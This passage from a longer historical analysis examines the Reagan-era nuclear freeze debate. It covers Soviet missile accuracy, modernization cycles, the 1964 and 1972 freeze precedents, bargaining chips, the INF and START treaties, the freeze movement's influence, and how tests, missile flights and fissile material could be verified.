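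Interviews with former Soviet officials support the same conclusion. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* reports that Moscow had accepted a deterrent role for nuclear forces by the late 1960s. The officials had seen satellite photographs of American silos and concluded that the silos held first-strike weapons, because they looked poorly protected and too close together. American analysts suspected the same of Soviet silos. Retired officers have reasons to remember their plans as defensive. Kataev was also one of those interviewed, so the interviews are not fully independent of his papers. The test results are stronger evidence because Soviet engineers recorded them for their own use.

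When Podvig's article appeared, *Nothing New Beneath The Sun* (2008), a post on the specialist blog Arms Control Wonk, called the outlines of the story "familiar enough". Sceptics had questioned the Soviet threat to American silos since the 1970s. Podvig added the missiles' measured performance. Reagan was relying on his own government's estimates, so Podvig's findings do not show that he lied about the silos. But according to the same estimates, which never established overall Soviet superiority, the rest of the American force could devastate the Soviet Union.

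### Three claims of inferiority

Even the evidence from 1982 contradicts the claim that the United States was inferior overall. The United States had more warheads, more accurate missiles and a much larger share of its force hidden from the other side. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that in early 1985 George Shultz, the secretary of state, and Weinberger told senators that increased spending had shifted the global balance of power towards the United States. The MX and Trident II were not yet in service, so either the earlier gap had been small or the two men meant something broader than strategic weapons.

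The claim about land-based counterforce is true in a weaker form. The Soviet Union had more warheads on ICBMs, and a cautious planner in 1982 had to take the official estimates seriously. But later evidence indicates that Soviet missiles were less accurate than Washington believed, and that an attack with two warheads per silo would have left about 370 to 460 of the 1,000 Minuteman silos intact, rather than the 200 to 250 that American intelligence expected. A comprehensive freeze would probably have locked in that lower accuracy and kept the Soviet force from doing much better. The first Soviet missiles with a CEP of 220 metres entered service in 1988, and Moscow decided to develop them only in 1983, so a ban on tests in 1982 would have stopped them.

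The Soviet Union led in intermediate-range missiles in Europe, even with British and French missiles counted on the Western side, and Podvig's corrections to the ICBM figures do not affect that lead. Thatcher's version of the lock-in charge was therefore sounder than Reagan's. It is a better argument for exempting Europe from a freeze, or for delaying one until NATO had deployed some of its missiles, than for rejecting a freeze on strategic weapons.

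## Why the date of a freeze matters when two sides modernize at different times

Critics could have conceded in 1982 that the two arsenals were equal and still objected to a freeze. States replace each generation of weapons every fifteen years or so, a pattern called the modernization cycle, and the two superpowers were at different points in theirs. A freeze on any given date could therefore have left one side with new weapons and the other with old ones it was about to replace.

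### Two equal countries on different schedules

Two hypothetical countries, A and B, have equally large forces and equally good engineers. Each replaces its whole force every 15 years, A in years 0, 15 and 30, and B in years 8 and 23. No real country replaces everything at once.

| Illustration: freeze begins in | Age of A's weapons | Age of B's weapons | Newer force | First renewal lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
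| Year 10 | 10 years | 2 years | B's, by 8 years | A's, in year 15 |
| Year 16 | 1 year | 8 years | A's, by 7 years | B's, in year 23 |
| Year 24 | 9 years | 1 year | B's, by 8 years | A's, in year 30 |

A freeze on any date leaves one side with the older force. B renews 8 years after A, and A renews 7 years after B, so a freeze leaves either B's force newer by 8 years or A's newer by 7. If B's schedule ran *d* years behind A's, the two gaps would be *d* and 15 − *d*, and they would disappear only if both countries renewed in the same year. A can avoid being frozen with the older force in year 10 by delaying the freeze until year 16, but then B would have the older force.

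Without a freeze, the countries take turns having the newer force. In every 15-year cycle, B's force is 8 years newer than A's for 7 years, and A's is 7 years newer than B's for 8 years, so the advantages are equal over the full cycle. A freeze stops this alternation, and whichever country is behind on the date it starts stays behind for as long as the freeze lasts.

A freeze also affects the two sides at different times. If it begins in year 10, A gives up a renewal planned for year 15, while B gives up nothing until year 23, so the freeze restrains only A for those eight years. Even a short freeze can have this effect if it bans testing. Suppose a new missile needs three years of flight tests. A would have to begin testing in year 12, so a freeze from year 10 to year 15 would delay its renewal to year 18. B would not need to start testing until year 20, so its renewal would not be delayed.

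If the freeze started after A finished its renewal, the two forces still wouldn't be equal, because A's weapons would be 7 years newer than B's. The build-down was one attempt to avoid this problem by letting both sides keep renewing their weapons while their totals fell.

How much an eight-year gap matters depends on what the weapons are for. Forsberg's terms allowed like-for-like replacement, so A could have replaced worn-out weapons, though only with others of the same design. An older missile can still destroy a city, but against silos, where accuracy matters most, it could be much less effective than one designed eight years later.

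### Present levels and planned forces

Each government can judge what it would lose under a freeze using either the forces it has today or the forces it expects to have as the baseline. Because these baselines lead to different conclusions, both governments can believe that the same freeze favours the other.

Suppose one country has 100 modern warheads and plans to have 150, while its rival has 80 and plans to have 100. A freeze leaves them at 100 and 80, and both can object using correct arithmetic. The rival looks at present levels and complains that it will be 20 warheads behind for good. The first country looks at both sides' plans and complains that it is giving up 50 warheads while the rival gives up only 20.

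But the rival's complaint is weaker than it looks, because if both countries carried out their plans, the rival would be 50 warheads behind instead of 20. A freeze at unequal levels is a bad bargain only for a country that expects to do better without one, so it is usually more useful to compare the freeze with the forces both countries plan to have.

Plans are unreliable, however. A government can announce a large programme shortly before negotiations and count its cancellation as a sacrifice. Legislatures also cut programmes, and rivals respond to them. Reagan wanted 100 MX missiles, and Congress eventually let him deploy 50. A negotiator who had credited the United States with all 100 in 1982 would have doubled the size of its concession in giving them up.

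The freeze movement mostly judged a freeze by present force levels. Reagan judged it by both present levels and planned forces, and his argument from planned forces could have been right even if his claim about the existing balance was wrong. If the trend was in America's favour, as *Negotiating Primacy* argues, the United States had more to lose from a freeze, even though it had less reason to complain about the existing balance.

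### When the superpowers renewed

These are the approximate years in which the main weapons entered service.

| Generation | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | Minuteman III (1970), Poseidon (1971) | SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 (about 1975) |
| 1980s | MX and B-1B (1986), Trident II (1990) | SS-25 (1985), SS-24 (1987) |

At the end of 1982 the American missiles in the first row were 11 or 12 years old, and the Soviet ones were about 7. The American missiles were older, as Reagan said, but the gap was smaller than the eight years in the illustration.

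The next renewals do not fit the illustration, in which B would not miss a renewal until eight years after A's loss. The Soviet Union would have lost the SS-25 in 1985, a year before the United States lost the MX and the B-1B, and the SS-24 in 1987.

A comprehensive freeze would have stopped these missiles even earlier by banning flight tests. The Soviet Union began testing the SS-24 and SS-25 between October 1982 and February 1983, and the United States first flew the MX in June 1983. If a freeze had taken effect in January 1983, neither side would have had a proven version of its next ICBM.

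The two countries would have lost different things, though. The SS-25 was a mobile missile with one warhead, and some SS-24s travelled on trains, so a freeze would have kept Soviet ICBMs in silos whose locations the United States knew. It would also have stopped the MX and Trident II, which could have attacked those silos more effectively than existing American missiles. The Soviet Union would have lost a way to protect its land-based force, but it would also have had less need for one.

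The longest American delay was in bombers. A freeze would have kept the B-52, a 1950s design, in service with no successor. The B-52 is the best example of the disadvantage Reagan described when he spoke of ageing forces.

For missiles, age was a poor guide to quality. The generation deployed around 1975 included the first Soviet missiles with multiple warheads that could each hit a different target. The United States had taken that step five years earlier with Minuteman III, and its older missiles were still more accurate. Both countries also improved their forces between generations. The United States sent Trident I to sea in 1979, and the Soviet Union replaced early SS-18s and SS-19s with better versions. An American planner in 1982 could fairly say that a freeze would come at a bad time for bombers, but not that American missiles had fallen a generation behind.

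### Washington's freeze proposal of 1964

In 1964 the positions were reversed. On 21 January, as an eighteen-nation disarmament conference reopened in Geneva, President Lyndon Johnson suggested that the two sides "explore freezing the numbers and kinds of their strategic nuclear vehicles", which meant freezing quality as well as numbers. The freeze would cover both offensive and defensive aircraft and missiles, according to his *Statement by the President on the Reopening of the Geneva Disarmament Conference* (Johnson, 1964). He left the production of nuclear explosives to a separate proposal and said his proposals could "endanger no one's safety".

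Earlier that month the president's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, had sent Defence Secretary Robert McNamara a list of sixteen possible offers. On the *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*, someone wrote "emphasis" beside a freeze on producing strategic delivery systems and "No" beside a halt to all arms production. Bundy wanted each item to be something the United States would really negotiate.

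The best account of what officials thought comes from a once-confidential history that the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wrote of its own work under Johnson. The agency first wanted to offer a 30 per cent cut in nuclear delivery vehicles with no cut in conventional forces. It failed to win approval for that offer, and the freeze came out of the discussion. The Committee of Principals, which included the secretaries of state and defence, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA director, then considered the terms. Its members argued about inspection and never settled how to treat missile defences or whether to allow quotas for production and testing.

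American officials agreed to protect the multilateral force, a planned NATO fleet of missile-carrying ships. They expected little difficulty, because they thought a freeze would take three or four years to negotiate and the fleet could exist by then. On that estimate, the freeze would have begun in 1967 or 1968, about when the United States completed its planned force of 1,054 ICBMs and 41 missile submarines. The officials could therefore propose an end to the build-up while expecting to finish most of their own first.

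Their private reasoning about cuts was more explicit. According to the agency's history, equal percentage reductions "would work to our advantage" because the United States was still ahead. The Joint Chiefs agreed in 1964 that a 30 per cent cut would be advantageous. They warned that the American lead in stocks of nuclear explosives would narrow after 1965 and that a halt to producing them might one day stop being worthwhile. In 1965 the agency estimated that a continued arms race would put the United States at a disadvantage within a few years, though the CIA and the Atomic Energy Commission questioned this.

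This doesn't prove that Johnson proposed the freeze in bad faith. Officials also wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and they thought other countries would be more willing to give up the bomb if the superpowers accepted limits. But some American officials knew that a government that expects its lead to shrink has a good reason to propose a freeze soon.

The Soviet delegation "vigorously rejected" the proposal, according to *Soviet Interests in Arms Control and Disarmament* (Bloomfield, Clemens and Griffiths, 1965), an MIT study commissioned by the arms control agency. At Geneva, Soviet diplomats objected mostly to other things. They attacked the freeze for permitting the multilateral force and asked why it left out tactical missiles. When the Americans presented their inspection plan in August, the Soviets called it excessive. Time's *Disarmament* reported the familiar Communist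 complaint that Western inspectors would be "NATO spies". The Soviet negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, hinted privately that something might be possible without inspections, but he offered no counterproposal.

The claim that Moscow refused to be frozen in inferiority comes mainly from American accounts. The agency concluded that the Soviet Union would not accept measures that "preserved U.S. nuclear superiority". Bloomfield and colleagues wrote that a freeze on delivery vehicles "would rule out all prospect of parity". They warned at the start of their study that they had no access to Soviet decision-makers and had to infer motives from circumstantial evidence.

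The inference is still reasonable because of what Moscow was willing to accept. In 1963 the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had proposed that each superpower keep a small "nuclear umbrella" of missiles until the end of general disarmament. American officials thought he meant fewer than 100 on each side. The United States opposed the idea, partly because making the two forces nearly equal would have ended American superiority. In 1964 Washington wanted a freeze and Moscow wanted cuts to a common level, but by 1982, under Reagan and Brezhnev, they had switched positions.

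Inspection could also have been a separate objection. In March 1964 the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, summed up his government's traditional policy as "no inspection without actual disarmament", according to the source notes in the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*. He was discussing closed nuclear plants, but the rule applied equally to a freeze. Under an inspected freeze, a country that was behind would have had to show foreigners how far behind it was without getting any cuts in return.

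The Soviet Union was also about to catch up. In the National Security Archive's *Memorandum for the Record* (1964), a senior official, apparently the CIA director, John McCone, wrote that he had told the secretary of state in September that he was increasingly concerned about the Soviet effort. He listed more single silos and tests of new and larger missiles. A freeze that year would probably have stopped most of this. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States. Moscow had reason to refuse a freeze whether it considered the forces it had in 1964 or the ones it was preparing to build.

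American planners also stood to lose from a freeze. A freeze on "kinds" would have prevented the United States from fitting several independently aimed warheads to its missiles, the improvement behind Minuteman III and Poseidon. In 1966 the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a complete test ban partly because they believed the United States needed tests to develop such warheads. Under Kennedy they had objected that one plan for reductions would "trade off our strategic nuclear superiority for virtually no concession". In January 1967, they also had serious reservations about the terms of a draft paper on freezing strategic forces. The American military lead that a freeze would have preserved was already shrinking.

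Neither government applied the argument consistently. Bloomfield and colleagues thought that Moscow was interested in a nuclear test moratorium after March 1958, when it had just completed a series of tests, partly because it wanted to keep its lead in rockets. It resumed testing in 1961 and called for a ban again that November, once it had the results it wanted. Washington rejected a Polish plan of February 1964 for a nuclear freeze in Central Europe on the grounds that it would restrict NATO without comparable limits on the forces in the western Soviet Union that threatened Europe. Yet in the same few months, the United States proposed a freeze that would have preserved its own advantage.

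Soviet suspicion lasted for years. In a letter of August 1967 (National Security Archive, 1967), the American ambassador in Moscow told the secretary of state that he had assured Dobrynin, "We were not trying to freeze an advantage". He may have meant it, since discussion had turned to limiting missile defences and the American lead was much smaller than in 1964, when Dobrynin would have had good reason not to believe him.

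The Soviet objection to a freeze in 1964 was better founded than Reagan's in 1982. In 1964 the United States had several times as many ICBMs as the Soviet Union and far more intercontinental bombers, while in 1982 each side led on some important measures. Even so, Moscow's refusal did not show that a freeze would have made it less safe. Bloomfield and colleagues credited the Soviet Union with a credible minimum deterrent from about 1954. By refusing, it gave up a chance to stop the American build-up early and then had to deter an American force with many more warheads, but it gained parity, which it evidently valued more.

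### The unequal launcher freeze of 1972

Eight years later the United States accepted a freeze that allowed it fewer missile launchers than the Soviet Union. The SALT I Interim Agreement, which President Nixon and Brezhnev signed in May 1972, held launchers for five years at 1,710 for the United States and 2,348 for the Soviet Union. The American figure was the force the United States already had, 1,054 ICBMs and 16 missiles on each of 41 submarines. The Soviet limit was 638 launchers higher, a ratio of nearly 1.4 to 1.

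The 1972 SALT I interim agreement locked in an American disadvantage in launcher numbers, but it was a good bargain for Washington given what each side was building. The United States had stopped adding launchers in 1967 and had none under construction, and its next class of missile submarine would not be ready before the agreement expired. The Soviet Union was still building silos and submarines. If it had gone on adding 200 launchers a year, an assumed figure, its lead after five years would have been 1,638 instead of 638. Nixon's negotiators gave up nothing they expected to have by 1977, and they limited a Soviet programme they had no plan to match.

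The agreement also addressed the starting-date problem by counting silos already under construction. This spared the Soviet Union from abandoning half-built ones, but such a rule rewards a government that starts building silos during negotiations.

Senator Henry Jackson objected to the unequal totals, though the American lead in warheads and bombers made them easier to defend. In 1972 Congress adopted his amendment asking that any later treaty not limit American strategic forces to levels inferior to the Soviet Union's. His standard, based on present numbers, left little room for the argument that a lower ceiling could be worth accepting if only the Soviet Union was building.

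The Soviet Union also modernized its missiles under the cap. Soviet engineers put the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 into existing silos, many of which they rebuilt for the purpose. A comprehensive freeze in May 1972 would have stopped all three before they entered service. It would also have left the United States with multiple-warhead missiles that the Soviet Union could not match, and Moscow would very probably have refused it for the reason Americans attributed to it in 1964. By 1982, when Brezhnev proposed a freeze on strategic arms, all three missiles were in service.

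## Would a freeze have removed the incentive to reduce?

Even a freeze that was fair at the start would have been a bad deal if it made later cuts less likely. Forsberg expected reductions to follow a freeze, but when Brezhnev offered one in May 1982, the White House said it would take away Moscow's reason to accept cuts.

### What each side would have had left to trade

The administration assumed that no government scraps weapons without getting something in return. In 1982 the United States could offer to cut weapons it had or to cancel weapons it planned. A comprehensive freeze would have cancelled both sides' planned weapons, leaving only existing forces to bargain with.

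A freeze would have left Washington with little to trade in Europe. It had no missiles there to exchange for 300 SS-20s, so it would have had to offer aircraft or concessions on strategic weapons. The argument that a freeze would have removed the incentive to reduce is weaker for strategic forces. The United States had more bombers and far more warheads at sea, and Soviet negotiators were already complaining that START protected American bomber weapons. Washington could still have offered cuts in those weapons under a freeze.

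The Soviet planning papers that Podvig studied give the administration some support, because their ceiling for ICBM warheads was not far above the 1982 total. The Soviet government was so close to its own target that it might well have been content with a freeze on numbers. But a comprehensive freeze would also have denied it the mobile missiles it was about to test, so it would still have had reason to worry.

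Cooper (2025), in *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip?*, gives the fullest recent defence of the administration's reasoning. A former Pentagon arms control official, he argues that a rival negotiates seriously only when it believes an arms race will end in stalemate. In one of his examples, President Johnson proposed in 1967 to freeze nuclear forces and give up missile defences. Moscow, which was catching up in missiles, refused and proposed equal, lower levels instead. It signed the SALT I agreements five years later, after it had caught up. Reagan likewise wanted to build first and agree afterwards.

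### Weapons built to be traded

A bargaining chip is a weapon that a government builds partly in order to give it up. Critics replied that governments usually keep these weapons. Hayes made this complaint during the SALT years in the title of *Equality + Bargaining Chips = Arms Race*. In *Chips to warheads*, the former Democratic senator Eugene McCarthy (1985) wrote that the Carter administration had taken the MX to the conference table "supposedly as a bargaining chip" and that Reagan was now producing it. He said much the same of cruise missiles.

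Woolf (2020), in *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization*, found a contradiction in using weapons programmes as bargaining chips, since a programme cannot both prove American commitment and be something Washington is ready to discard. Soviet leaders had less reason to make concessions for a weapon if they thought the United States would give it up anyway, and American officials who came to believe in the weapon would not trade it away.

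The second outcome was common. In 1970 the United States began deploying missiles with multiple warheads, which Cooper counts among the pressures that led to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The United States kept these missiles after the treaty, and the Soviet versions that followed became the threat to American silos. The Scowcroft commission justified the MX partly as a way to win cuts in heavy Soviet missiles. Woolf found no evidence that the administration ever planned to cancel the MX, and START I did not stop it. The United States agreed to give up the missile only in START II, in 1993, when the Pentagon had lost interest in it, and that treaty never took effect.

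Cooper disagrees about START I. He says the treaty curtailed MX production and led to the cancellation of the Midgetman and of a plan to carry the MX on trains. But Congress had a large part in holding the MX to 50 missiles, so the treaty was not the only cause of that limit.

Two programmes were eventually traded. One was Safeguard, a missile defence system that survived a Senate vote in 1969 only because the vice-president broke a tie. The Nixon administration defended it the next year as a bargaining chip, and the 1972 treaty limited it so tightly that the United States built one site and soon closed it. The other was the American missile force in Europe. In both cases, support at home or among allies was uncertain, which perhaps made the weapons easier to give up but also made the threat to build them less convincing.

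Reagan's own missile defence programme shows how a bargaining chip can become something its supporters refuse to trade. He announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research effort on shooting down ballistic missiles, in March 1983. Before his first summit with Gorbachev, the Heritage Foundation's *Why SDI Is No Bargaining Chip* argued that "no conceivable Soviet offer" of cuts could justify giving up or delaying SDI.

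### From the walkout to two treaties

When the first American missiles reached Europe in November 1983, Soviet negotiators left the INF talks, and the START talks stopped too. In January 1985 George Shultz and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, agreed to negotiate again, with separate talks on intermediate-range missiles, strategic forces and space. The talks opened in March, the month Gorbachev took office.

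According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Moscow at first repeated an old demand for as many SS-20 warheads as the American cruise missiles and the British and French forces had combined. Its position changed between October 1986 and June 1987. Woolf writes that Gorbachev first offered to remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe while keeping some in Asia, then to eliminate shorter-range missiles as well, and finally to ban both kinds everywhere.

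The INF Treaty of December 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and allowed inspectors to visit the sites. The United States destroyed 846 missiles. Woolf puts the Soviet figure at about 1,750, but the magazine's total of 2,692 for both countries would make it 1,846. Either way, the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States, and the gap in warheads was even wider.

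START I, signed in July 1991, allowed each side 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, although its counting rules left out some bomber weapons. No more than 4,900 of the warheads could be on ballistic missiles. That limit was about a third below the total of about 7,400 that each side had in 1982, and close to the 5,000 Reagan proposed that year. The treaty also limited heavy ICBMs to 1,540 warheads, half the number on the Soviet SS-18s.

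So the United States built and deployed new weapons and eventually got cuts to near the levels it had asked for. But the talks took nine years, and both sides added weapons while they continued. By 1988 the Soviet Union had about 800 more ICBM warheads than in 1982, and the United States had put the MX and the B-1B into service.

### Why Moscow agreed

Cooper gives most weight to the American missiles in Europe, and his main evidence is interviews with American officials. Elaine Bunn, who worked on the INF talks, told him the deployments were "absolutely essential". Ronald Lehman, then on the National Security Council staff, recalled that the Soviets became serious in 1985, before Gorbachev took over. This date is Cooper's best point because Gorbachev cannot then have caused the return to talks. But these officials were judging a policy they had helped carry out, and they could see how Soviet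 negotiators behaved but could not see why the Politburo had changed its instructions.

Returning to negotiations was also a much smaller step than giving up every SS-20. In April 1985, seventeen months after the American missiles began arriving, Gorbachev was still offering a halt that would have left 414 SS-20s in place. The growing number of American missiles may have added pressure, but it is unlikely to explain by itself why Moscow agreed in 1987 to the elimination it had refused for years.

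Woolf thinks Gorbachev's wish to transform the Soviet Union mattered at least as much. She points out that American defence spending rose by 34 per cent between 1981 and 1986, and that the START talks made no progress during the rise and began to advance only after it had stalled. Her comparison is flawed because weapons take years to build after they are funded. The first MX missiles and B-1Bs entered service in 1986, when the talks picked up, so Soviet leaders may have been reacting to the weapons rather than the budgets.

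Podvig, whom Cooper cites on Woolf's side, also stresses Gorbachev's rise and his plans for reform. Cooper suggests that the cost of the arms race may have helped bring Gorbachev to power, which would connect this explanation with the American build-up. He also reports that the chief Soviet START negotiator privately admitted to his American counterpart that economic worries mattered. But he cites the historian Beth Fischer too, whose *The Myth of Triumphalism* is among recent works that question whether the arms race drove the Soviet economy to collapse. If Moscow mainly needed to save money, a freeze would also have saved some.

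Other historians focus on Reagan. According to Maar, Paul Lettow and Martin and Annelise Anderson portray him as wanting to abolish nuclear weapons. Peterson (2011), in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?*, notes that in 1945 Reagan, then an actor, belonged to a group that favoured abolishing atomic weapons, and that he later believed a build-up could lead to deep cuts. Maar objects that the admiring accounts neglect domestic politics.

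Reagan's dislike of the weapons helps explain why Washington agreed. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official behind the zero option, expected Moscow to reject it and wanted the propaganda victory, according to Peterson. Reagan liked the proposal because it was simple and cut weapons instead of limiting their growth. When Gorbachev accepted something even broader, the United States signed. Thomas Graham, who represented the arms control agency at the talks, told Cooper, "We got far more than we ever expected." His surprise is evidence against the idea that the administration had planned the result.

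Wittner writes that by the early 1990s the freeze campaign and allied groups had achieved the campaign's objectives. That is hard to accept as it stands, since the MX, the B-1B and Trident II all entered service. Peterson argues that Wittner gives the movement too much credit for ending the arms race and ignores its failure to influence policy in Reagan's second term. The Gallup Organization asked its last question about the freeze in September 1984, three years before the INF Treaty. If the movement had an effect, it was probably earlier, on what Washington said and when it agreed to talk.

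### What the movement changed in Washington

European pressure did more to bring about the first talks. Wittner, in *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, finds the earliest sign of public influence in early 1981, when West European leaders pressed a divided administration to resume the INF negotiations. Using the Reagan Library's files and the freeze campaign's papers, Santese (2023) agrees in *The SDI* that the White House worried mainly about European protesters until the end of that year.

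The evidence for the opening of START is better. In the spring of 1982, Time's *START Turns to STALL* reported that pressure for talks had been building for months, and Henry Jackson and seven other senators had just added to that pressure. In a memo of 22 April that Peterson quotes, William Clark, the national security adviser, urged his White House colleagues to stress "the President's role as a peacemaker". He also wanted them to promote START heavily. Reagan discussed the American position with his National Security Council on 21 April and 3 May, announced it at Eureka College on 9 May, and signed the directive setting its goals on 14 May. According to the State Department, the council discussed the subject again a week later.

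Santese connects the Eureka speech to an interdepartmental group formed to counter the freeze campaign. She argues that pressure from the public, Congress and NATO governments in effect forced Reagan to present his proposal before completing the build-up he thought he needed for bargaining. If she is right, the administration did not follow its own rule of building up first.

The movement also had some effect on weapons. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, credited it with spurring Congress to refuse, in December 1982, to pay for immediate production of the MX. But they acknowledged that Congress had only held up the money, and it later relented. Peterson concludes that the build-up continued "unabated" and that Reagan treated the freeze as a problem for his re-election, never as a policy to consider.

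Peterson writes that after the Republican losses in November 1982, the White House decided to attack the freeze directly, an effort that culminated in two speeches in March 1983. On 8 March Reagan criticized the freeze and called the Soviet Union an evil empire. On 23 March, a week after the House opened its debate on the freeze, he announced SDI and spoke of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Santese reads the second speech as an attempt to take over the movement's language, following guidelines that officials drew up in 1982.

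The timing and wording of Reagan's speech fit Santese's reading that SDI was a response to the freeze movement, and the historian Frances FitzGerald also attributes the speech to domestic politics. But Santese cites no memo proposing SDI as an answer to the freeze, and she notes that the announcement surprised some of Reagan's staff, which would be odd if it had come out of a coordinated campaign. If Santese and Cooper are both right, the movement helped produce a programme that Cooper counts as leverage over Moscow.

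### What might have followed a freeze

The two governments never tried a comprehensive freeze, so the treaties they later signed are not proof that a freeze would have prevented them. If the American missiles in Europe were the main cause of the INF Treaty, a freeze in 1982 would probably have kept the SS-20s in place for longer. If Gorbachev's policy was the main cause, he could have offered deep cuts under a freeze too. A freeze might have prevented the Soviet walkout, which interrupted START for more than a year, but it might also have eased the burden that made Gorbachev want cuts.

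The nearest precedent is the 1972 agreement on launchers, which left the Soviet Union with over 600 more than the United States. Seven years later, the Soviet Union signed SALT II, which would have required it to retire about 250 launchers to reach a common ceiling. So a government with a frozen lead was willing to give up some of it. The precedent is imperfect, because the cut was small and both countries had kept improving their missiles under the 1972 limits and had new weapons to bargain over.

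How much harm the wrong choice would have done also depends on the period considered. A freeze in late 1982 would have held each side at about 7,400 missile warheads, fewer than they had while START was being negotiated but more than the 4,900 the treaty allowed. On these numbers alone, the administration's course was better only if a freeze would have blocked cuts well into the 1990s.

Soviet records could narrow the disagreement. The Politburo minutes of May 1983 are too early to explain why the Soviet position changed. The discussions of late 1984 that led to the return to Geneva would be more useful, as would the papers from 1986 and 1987 on why Moscow stopped insisting that British and French forces be counted. A General Staff study of what the Soviet Union should demand after a freeze, if anyone wrote one, would be the most direct evidence.

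## Could a freeze on testing, production and deployment be verified?

Another reason the Reagan administration gave for rejecting a freeze was that nobody could check whether the Soviet Union was complying. The SALT agreements offered little guidance on how to verify a comprehensive freeze, which would also have covered tests and factories. SALT negotiators had mostly limited what satellites could count, and Lowenthal and Freedman note that this is why the agreements capped launchers instead of weapons.

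Governments checked compliance mainly by national technical means, which are satellites, radars and other monitoring done from outside the other state's territory. The Federation of American Scientists' *Verification of a Freeze* (1982) applied these methods to each part of a model agreement. At the Federation's hearing that September, Forsberg and Garwin testified before a panel that included von Hippel and Carl Duckett, the CIA's deputy director for science and technology until 1976.

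### Nuclear tests

Seismometers can detect an underground nuclear explosion thousands of kilometres away. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, producing strong compressional waves and fairly weak surface waves. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, and the surface waves are usually stronger. Many earthquakes also start deeper than anyone can drill. These differences identify large explosions well, but the surface waves from a small one can be lost in background noise. *On-Site Inspection for Arms Control* (Shearer, 1985), a study by an Air Force colonel, gave this difficulty as the main reason the superpowers had no complete test ban. Paul Warnke, a former chief arms negotiator, told the September hearing that Moscow had given way on all three major problems by the end of 1977, and that Washington had lacked enthusiasm.

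The Threshold Test Ban, signed in 1974, set a harder task. It allowed tests of up to 150 kilotons, so monitors had to measure an explosion as well as detect it. They estimated the yield from the seismic magnitude, *m*, with a formula of roughly this kind:

m = a + 0.75 × log₁₀ Y

Y is the yield in kilotons, and *a* depends on the rock around the test. If analysts set *a* too low by 0.3, they overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5. A legal 100-kiloton Soviet test would then look like an illegal 250-kiloton one. This was a danger because American scientists had worked out much of the relationship in Nevada, where the rock carries seismic waves less well than the rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan.

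Under a complete ban, monitors don't have to measure a test's yield, since any nuclear explosion is a violation. Warnke therefore thought a complete ban would be easier to verify than a 150-kiloton limit. But monitors would also have to detect very small explosions. A government can muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which at low yields can weaken the seismic signal by a factor of about 70. A 5-kiloton test might then look like a 70-ton one, though the cavity would have to be tens of metres across and satellites might detect the digging.

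During the Carter years, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to put unmanned seismic stations on one another's territory and to allow inspections of suspicious events. A government that refused an inspection would have looked guilty. About half the details were still unsettled, but according to the federation's model, a cheater under these arrangements could carry out only occasional tests of very low yield, and even those would risk discovery.

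### Missile flights

American monitors watched Soviet missile tests closely. Infrared satellites detected the launches, listening posts in Turkey, Norway and western China covered the test ranges, and radars in Alaska and on a ship in the Pacific tracked the warheads coming down. A new missile or a major modification needed 20 to 30 test firings, which were too many to hide.

Duckett was "very confident" that for the first five years of a freeze the United States would detect significant changes in Soviet weapons, particularly ICBMs, fairly early. He was less comfortable with a longer freeze, because engineers would have time to look for ways around it. For example, they could test a new guidance system on space rockets and then fit it to missiles, possibly within months. Forsberg replied that observers could attend missile maintenance, at announced times or at random. She thought that rejecting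 a freeze over slight secret upgrades would be "throwing out the baby with the bathwater".

Garwin doubted that a complete ban on missile flight tests was wise. He thought submarine missiles had to be fired occasionally to remain a dependable deterrent, and he expected a ban to push military testing into the space programme. The Soviet freeze proposal of October 1983 would also have allowed tests of missiles already in service. With such exceptions, monitors would have had to distinguish reliability tests from development tests. The Americans could count flights very well but were worse at interpreting them, as their overestimate of Soviet accuracy showed. Such mistakes would have mattered much less under a complete ban.

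### Nuclear material and warheads

Plutonium for weapons comes from reactors, which give off a great deal of heat. Producing a gram of plutonium generates roughly one megawatt of heat for a day. If each warhead needed 5 kilograms, a secret programme making 100 warheads a year would need a reactor running constantly at almost 1,400 megawatts, which would be very hard to hide from an infrared satellite. Plants that enrich uranium with centrifuges use much less power and are easier to hide. According to the National Academies, freeze supporters said American intelligence had already identified the Soviet production plants and could confirm with high confidence that they had closed.

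Civilian power reactors would have stayed open, and some military reactors would have had to make tritium for existing warheads. To monitor both, supporters relied on the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert material from civilian use. Operators declare how much material they have. Inspectors audit the accounts, measure samples, and leave seals and cameras to detect any movement of material between visits.

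Safeguards cannot account for every kilogram of plutonium. In a plant that handles 5,000 kilograms a year, a 1 per cent measurement error is 50 kilograms, enough for about ten warheads. Ten more warheads would have added little to the Soviet Union's tens of thousands, though they would be alarming in a country with no nuclear weapons.

Existing material was a bigger problem. Duckett told Forsberg that establishing the initial inventory might be one of the most critical questions, because the exact quantity on hand was "not well understood". If American analysts underestimated material for 30,000 warheads by 5 per cent, they would miss enough for 1,500. A government could have turned that hidden stock into warheads without running a reactor. No negotiation had dealt with this problem. The United States last proposed a halt to producing weapons material early in the Nixon administration, and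 Warnke said that Carter's officials dropped the idea before they considered how to verify it, partly because they wanted thousands of cruise missile warheads.

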